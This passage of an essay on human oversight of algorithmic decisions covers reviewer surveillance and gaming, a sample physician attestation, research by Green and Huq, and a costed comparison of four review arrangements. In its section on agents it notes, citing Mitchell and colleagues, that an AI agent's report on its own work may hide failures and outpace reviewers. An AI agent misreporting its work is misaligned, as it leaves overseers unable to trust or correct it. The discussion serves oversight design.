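### Surveillance and gaming

A record of which pages a physician opened, and for how long, also shows how she works, and an insurer could use it to find out which physicians are slow. Reviewers who expect that will hurry, which undermines the judgment the record is meant to check. They may also avoid writing down doubts if a manager or an opposing lawyer will read them.

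Collecting less data would help. Logs of opened records and decision times are useful to a patient who challenges a refusal. Keystroke timing and webcam monitoring add little, because neither can show what somebody was thinking. The insurer should tell staff what data it records, who can see the data and when it deletes them, and agree the rules with staff representatives. Staff should know that the queue contains seeded errors, but not which cases they are. Reviewers can see their own results for training, while managers see results for the team. If a reviewer with a reasonable caseload approves hundreds of files without opening them, looking at that individual would be justified.

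A team's low detection rate is a reason to examine the design of the job first. The EDPS suggests asking why the system produced so many alerts, or why the procedures didn't help, before asking why the operator missed one. If all five directors catch 40% of seeded errors when they spend 90 seconds on each case, replacing one of them won't help much.

People will game any measure that affects their pay or reputation. Reviewers who must spend a minimum time on each file will leave files open, and those expected to override a certain share of drafts will reject a few to meet the target. Colleagues may warn each other about a seeded case, or learn to recognise one from an odd date. Managers can plant easy errors or add staff for the week of an audit. Any single measure will soon become unreliable. Several measures are harder to fake at once, especially if an outside auditor chooses the seeded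 cases and the sample, and doesn't announce the dates.

### An attestation for the medical director

The statement below is for the letter to the 79-year-old patient in the rehabilitation clinic. Somebody can check its claims against her chart and the decision record. The director would have had to fill in the line about falls. If he had found the nurse's entry, he would have had to explain why the patient could go home anyway, and he might well have decided that she couldn't. If he had written "none" without looking, her chart would have shown that the statement was false, and a medical board could have disciplined him for it. The insurer's software should fill in the number of cases so that he can't understate it.

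> I am Dr [name], a licensed physician. I have decided that your cover for inpatient rehabilitation will end on [date]. An AI system predicted this date and drafted this letter. You can ask for a copy of its draft and of the changes I made.
>
> Before I saw the prediction, I read your treating doctor's recommendation and the nursing and physiotherapy notes for the past seven days, and I wrote down my own view of whether you could manage at home. The notes mention these falls or other setbacks: [details, or "none"]. I took them into account as follows: [explanation].
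>
> I believe that you no longer need inpatient care because [reasons specific to this patient].
>
> I have not examined you. I [spoke / did not speak] to the staff on your ward. I did not check [records or questions left unchecked]. I did not test how accurate the AI system is in general; [name and position] at [insurer] answers for that.
>
> I decided [number] cases on the day I decided yours, and spent [number] minutes on your file. I had the authority to continue your cover, and would have faced no penalty for doing so.
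>
> You or your doctor can ask me to explain this decision on [telephone number]. If you appeal, a different physician will consider your case without seeing the AI system's prediction.
>
> [Signature, date and time]

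## When is a human signature the wrong safeguard?

A medical director's signature can be the wrong safeguard even when he has enough time, a well-designed screen and an honest attestation to sign. The system may be unfit for the job, in which case nobody should be approving its drafts. It may also be so accurate, or so fast, that his approval adds mistakes and delay without making patients safer.

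### Approval as an excuse

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend human review. Twenty restrict decisions made by software alone, 14 emphasize that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies call for. For instance, police officers in London judged a live face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were. American judges regularly departed from risk scores, but often to detain people whose scores supported release.

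Green also argues that these policies do harm, because the promise of a human reviewer persuades people to accept tools they would otherwise reject. One of his examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The judges worried about the score's errors and biases but still let sentencing courts use it, as long as those courts exercised discretion and didn't let the score determine the sentence. They upheld Loomis's sentence on the ground that the trial court would have imposed it anyway.

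Green argues that a score is pointless if it never changes a sentence, and needs a better defence than the judge's discretion if it does. This objection is a little unfair to the court, since a score could properly tip a close case. But people often don't notice how much a score has influenced them, so a judge's assurance that it made no difference is weak evidence.

Human review can also shift blame from those who provide a system to those who use it. Police in Detroit arrested an innocent man after a false face recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who said the investigation had failed, not the technology. The detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated properly, but the chief's department gave them an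 unreliable tool.

Green would make institutions justify a system before they use it. An agency would have to show that the system is reliable, that the decision suits software, and that people can oversee the system in the way the agency proposes. It would test that oversight in experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who will do the work. It would then publish its case and wait for approval from an elected body or a public consultation. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council has discussed their reports in public and agreed. Under such a rule, the department behind Robodebt would have had to publish its averaging method, and an outside lawyer might well have noticed that it was unlawful.

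Green's proposal has drawbacks. An agency could write a persuasive report about a poor system, and a busy council could approve it without proper scrutiny. The proposal also makes human decisions the default when the evidence is unclear, even though nobody has had to show that those decisions are good. If officials get 15% of cases wrong and new software would get 10% wrong, each month of consultation leads to more wrong decisions. Green's summary of the research is also more pessimistic than some later evidence. Northwell's radiologists were usually right when they overruled their software, and Green cites a study of child welfare staff who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But his proposal allows for such cases, because an agency could present evidence that its reviewers are good.

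*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) criticises the way people talk about human review. Humanwashing makes an AI system sound better than it is by mentioning a "human in the loop", much as greenwashing makes a product sound better for the environment than it is. The paper notes that the phrase makes literal sense for a remotely supervised robot, whose sensors send information to a controller that sends instructions back. Most decisions about people have no such loop, so the phrase doesn't tell us what the human does. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human has on decisions and what evidence shows it. If no effect is evident, they suspect humanwashing. These are sensible questions to put to a supplier, though reviewers may be useful even if nobody has measured their effect.

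### When the system is more accurate

In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes an imaginary hospital tool, DocBot, that diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, while doctors manage 80%. Suppose each diagnosis is a yes or no, and the doctors' mistakes are unrelated to DocBot's. A doctor and DocBot would then disagree on 26 of every 100 patients, and DocBot would be right on 18 of those. A doctor who always followed her own opinion would make 20 errors, compared with DocBot's 10. To do better than DocBot, she would have to override it selectively and be right more than half the time when she did.

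The American law professor Aziz Huq thinks this problem is common. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020), he treats the US federal sentencing guidelines as a very simple algorithm. Judges had to follow them until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Differences between judges then grew sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew too. Consistent sentences aren't necessarily accurate, though, and the guidelines may have been consistently too harsh. Huq also cites more direct evidence from studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them.

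Refusing to use a good system can also hurt people. Huq mentions Flint, Michigan, which had a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave it up under pressure from residents and went back to human judgment, which had a far lower hit rate.

### When nobody can read it all

Nevada's employment department planned to have an AI system draft rulings on disputed unemployment claims, using the hearing transcript and the evidence. A human referee would review each draft, then sign or revise it. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), the aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A referee can't read much of a transcript in that time. The department would also investigate any discrepancy when a referee disagreed with a draft, which would give referees another reason to agree.

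The department could settle for a smaller saving. If a referee spent half an hour on each ruling, 1,000 rulings would take 500 hours. That is six times as long as under the plan, but only a sixth of the original 3,000 hours.

AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task on their own, make the problem worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users approve one request after another until they stop paying attention. An agent also produces plans, messages and records faster than anyone can read them, and its report on its own work may hide failures. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming the agent will follow its plan, and their skills may fade. Mitchell and colleagues warn that poor oversight could reinforce itself if developers train later systems on careless approvals.

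If the insurer replaced its drafting system with an agent that requested records, wrote letters and stopped payments, asking for approval 20 times in each case, reviewers would get 24,000 requests a day from 1,200 cases. At ten seconds each, these would take 67 hours of work a day. A single approval at the end of each case would be quicker, but the agent might already have stopped the payments.

Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human oversight and support it better. They propose that developers add pauses at important points, and that institutions rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and help them keep up their skills. These ideas come mostly from research on older kinds of automation and still need testing with agents. An institution can also limit what an agent can do. If the insurer's agent could request records freely but could not stop a payment, a physician would make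 one decision about each refusal, before it did any harm.

### A person who can hear you

Even when a system makes few errors, someone who gets a refusal may want to tell a person what the file leaves out and ask for an exception. Huq traces legal support for this to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging a person's conduct on the basis of automated profiling, though it had little practical effect. *The right to human decision* reports that the African Union, China, the EU and the United States, among others, have since endorsed a right to human review of important AI decisions.

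Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, couldn't get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her by mistake, and the error came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq rejects the case as an argument for human review, because people with bad claims would appeal too, and some would win benefits that could have gone to somebody in need. Wealthier people might be the most likely to appeal. Reviewers might prevent more errors by testing the system than by reopening individual cases. And where the law lists the facts that count, an unusual circumstance shouldn't change the result, whether a person or a machine decides. Huq would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system that meets professional standards and respects due process, privacy and equality.

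He is persuasive about predictions, but Taylor's problem was a factual error that she could have helped correct. Studies of probation officers who second-guess a risk score offer little evidence about clerks who fix wrong records. Better testing would help later applicants, but it would not meet Taylor's immediate need for housing.

The listener may not have to be human. Huq was writing about tools that sort people by a fixed set of facts. A language model can read a letter about an unforeseen problem and respond to it, and it might well give people a longer hearing than an overworked official could. Making exceptions is harder to leave to a model, because somebody has to answer for granting one to one applicant and refusing it to the next. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) also argues that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations,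 which the usual case for machines overlooks.

In-Mind lists some practical reasons for wanting a person involved. People expect a human to be easier to persuade, able to explain the decision, and there to take responsibility if it goes wrong. Someone who signs a decision letter can help with these only if they can be reached, can see the file and have the power to change the result. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, criticizes work on human oversight for usually concentrating on the professional using the system. Ji thinks it matters more whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. For that purpose, an appeals officer who listens to a patient is more useful than a director who signed the patient's letter without reading it.

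### Do people find human decisions fairer?

People often see human decisions as fairer than algorithmic ones, but it depends on the decision. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2018 American experiment in which people thought algorithms and humans were about equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling work, but thought algorithms were less fair at hiring and evaluating employees. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), people generally rated human judges as fairer than AI judges, though in some circumstances an AI court seemed no less fair.

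People can also choose one kind of decision-maker and then prefer the decisions of another. In the online experiment reported in *Ruled by robots* (2024), more than 60% of participants chose an algorithm over a human to redistribute money, but they rated the humans' decisions more favourably. Their ratings depended mainly on what they gained and what they thought was fair. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, the law professor Cary Coglianese defends Huq and suggests that many people would accept automated government if the alternative was a wait of several years. He mentions eBay's automated system for settling disputes, whose users are apparently more likely to return to the site than people who never had a dispute.

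Adding a human reviewer seems to remove most of people's discomfort with algorithmic decisions. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 people about sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants rated a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation as fair as a human working alone, even when the review was minimal. Human review closed the fairness gap completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. A smaller experiment, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), also found that people rated AI judges as less fair than human judges, but saw little difference between human judges working alone and those working with AI.

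The participants were judging other people's cases, and might have been more critical if their own liberty or money had been at stake. But if a glance reassures the public as much as a careful check does, an institution that wants only public acceptance has no reason to pay for the careful check. Surveys of perceived fairness therefore can't show whether a signature protects anyone.

### Four arrangements

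An institution could have someone sign every case, or only the risky ones. It could have one named official sign for the system as a whole, with regular audits. Or it could automate the decisions and let people appeal to a human.

To compare them, suppose a benefits agency's system proposes 10,000 refusals, of which 2% are wrong. A careful check takes ten minutes, catches half of the wrong refusals and mistakenly overturns 0.5% of the right ones. The riskiest 2,000 cases contain 60% of the errors. Auditors spend 20 minutes on each of 500 random refusals, and what they learn halves the future error rate. One in ten people with a wrong refusal appeals, and 80% of them win. One in a hundred people with a correct refusal appeals, and 5% of them win. Each appeal takes an hour.

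| Arrangement | Wrong decisions left | Delay | Officials' time | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign every case | 149 | Every refusal waits for a signer | 1,667 hours | A named person who has seen the file |
| Sign risky cases | 149 | One refusal in five waits | 333 hours | A named person, but only in the risky cases |
| One official signs for the system, with audits | 190 now, about 100 in the next 10,000 | None | 167 hours, plus the work of fixing the system | Somebody who answers for the system but hasn't seen the case |
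| Automate, with human appeal | 189 | None at first, but people with wrong refusals wait for an appeal | 118 hours | A person who can change the result, for those who ask |

At these rates, signing every case takes five times as long as signing only the risky ones and leaves about the same number of wrong decisions. Checking the other 8,000 refusals would correct 40 wrong refusals but add about 40 wrong payments. The extra review would still be worthwhile if wrongly refusing a benefit did much more harm than wrongly paying one. The result also depends on the agency knowing which cases are risky. If the errors were spread evenly, checking 2,000 cases would catch only 20 of them.

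Signing every case suits decisions that are few, serious and hard to reverse, especially if the signer can find out things the system can't. Taking a child from a family is one such decision. So is ending the hip patient's care, because a physician can ring the ward, and a second fall may do permanent damage before the patient wins an appeal.

Requiring signatures only for risky cases works well when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a design for allocating humanitarian aid in which the system ranks households and queues them for human review, but "may not reject anyone on its own". A person makes the decisions and must be able to explain them. This is a good rule, but if the aid runs out before the reviewers reach the end of the queue, the last households get nothing even though nobody has rejected them. Someone should therefore also check a sample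 from the bottom of the ranking.

One official's signature for the whole system is probably enough when decisions are frequent, follow clear rules and have small, reversible effects, as in calculating routine tax refunds. Green thinks governments should rely mainly on algorithms where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. The official's signature would mean that she has seen evidence of how often the system is wrong and accepts responsibility for using it, and she needs the power to switch it off.

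Automation with a human appeal suits mistakes that the person affected will notice, can easily prove and can safely wait to have corrected, such as a parking fine for a car they have already sold. It suits Utah's prescribing pilot less well, because a patient who gets the drug they asked for has no reason to appeal, even if it will damage their kidneys. It also works badly for people who are too ill or frightened to complain. In the agency example, if half of the people with wrong refusals appealed instead of a tenth, the agency would correct 80 errors instead of 16.

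The agency could sign the risky cases, audit a sample and hear appeals in about 600 hours altogether, little more than a third of the time it would take to sign everything. The audit would find faults in cases that nobody signs, and every applicant could appeal to a person.

### When not to use AI

Some systems are unacceptable however well people review them. Green wants to ban police face recognition, and he argues that greater accuracy wouldn't remove its threat to civil liberties. Police forces that use it to find dangerous suspects would disagree. Whether police may use it is a question for legislators, and an officer can't settle it by approving a match.

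Other systems have no clear target to predict. Huq cites software that grades teachers without any good measure of what a teacher contributes. A head teacher could sign every grade and an auditor could check a thousand, but neither would know what a correct grade looked like. Huq would also keep machines away from decisions that need moral judgment. Green would leave a decision entirely to people if it needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm isn't trustworthy.

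An institution that won't pay for a careful signer should also do without AI in decisions that need one. Nevada's referees took three hours over a ruling because they had to read the evidence and write down their reasons. If the department can't spare half an hour for a referee to check an AI draft properly, claimants may be better off waiting for a referee to write the ruling without AI.
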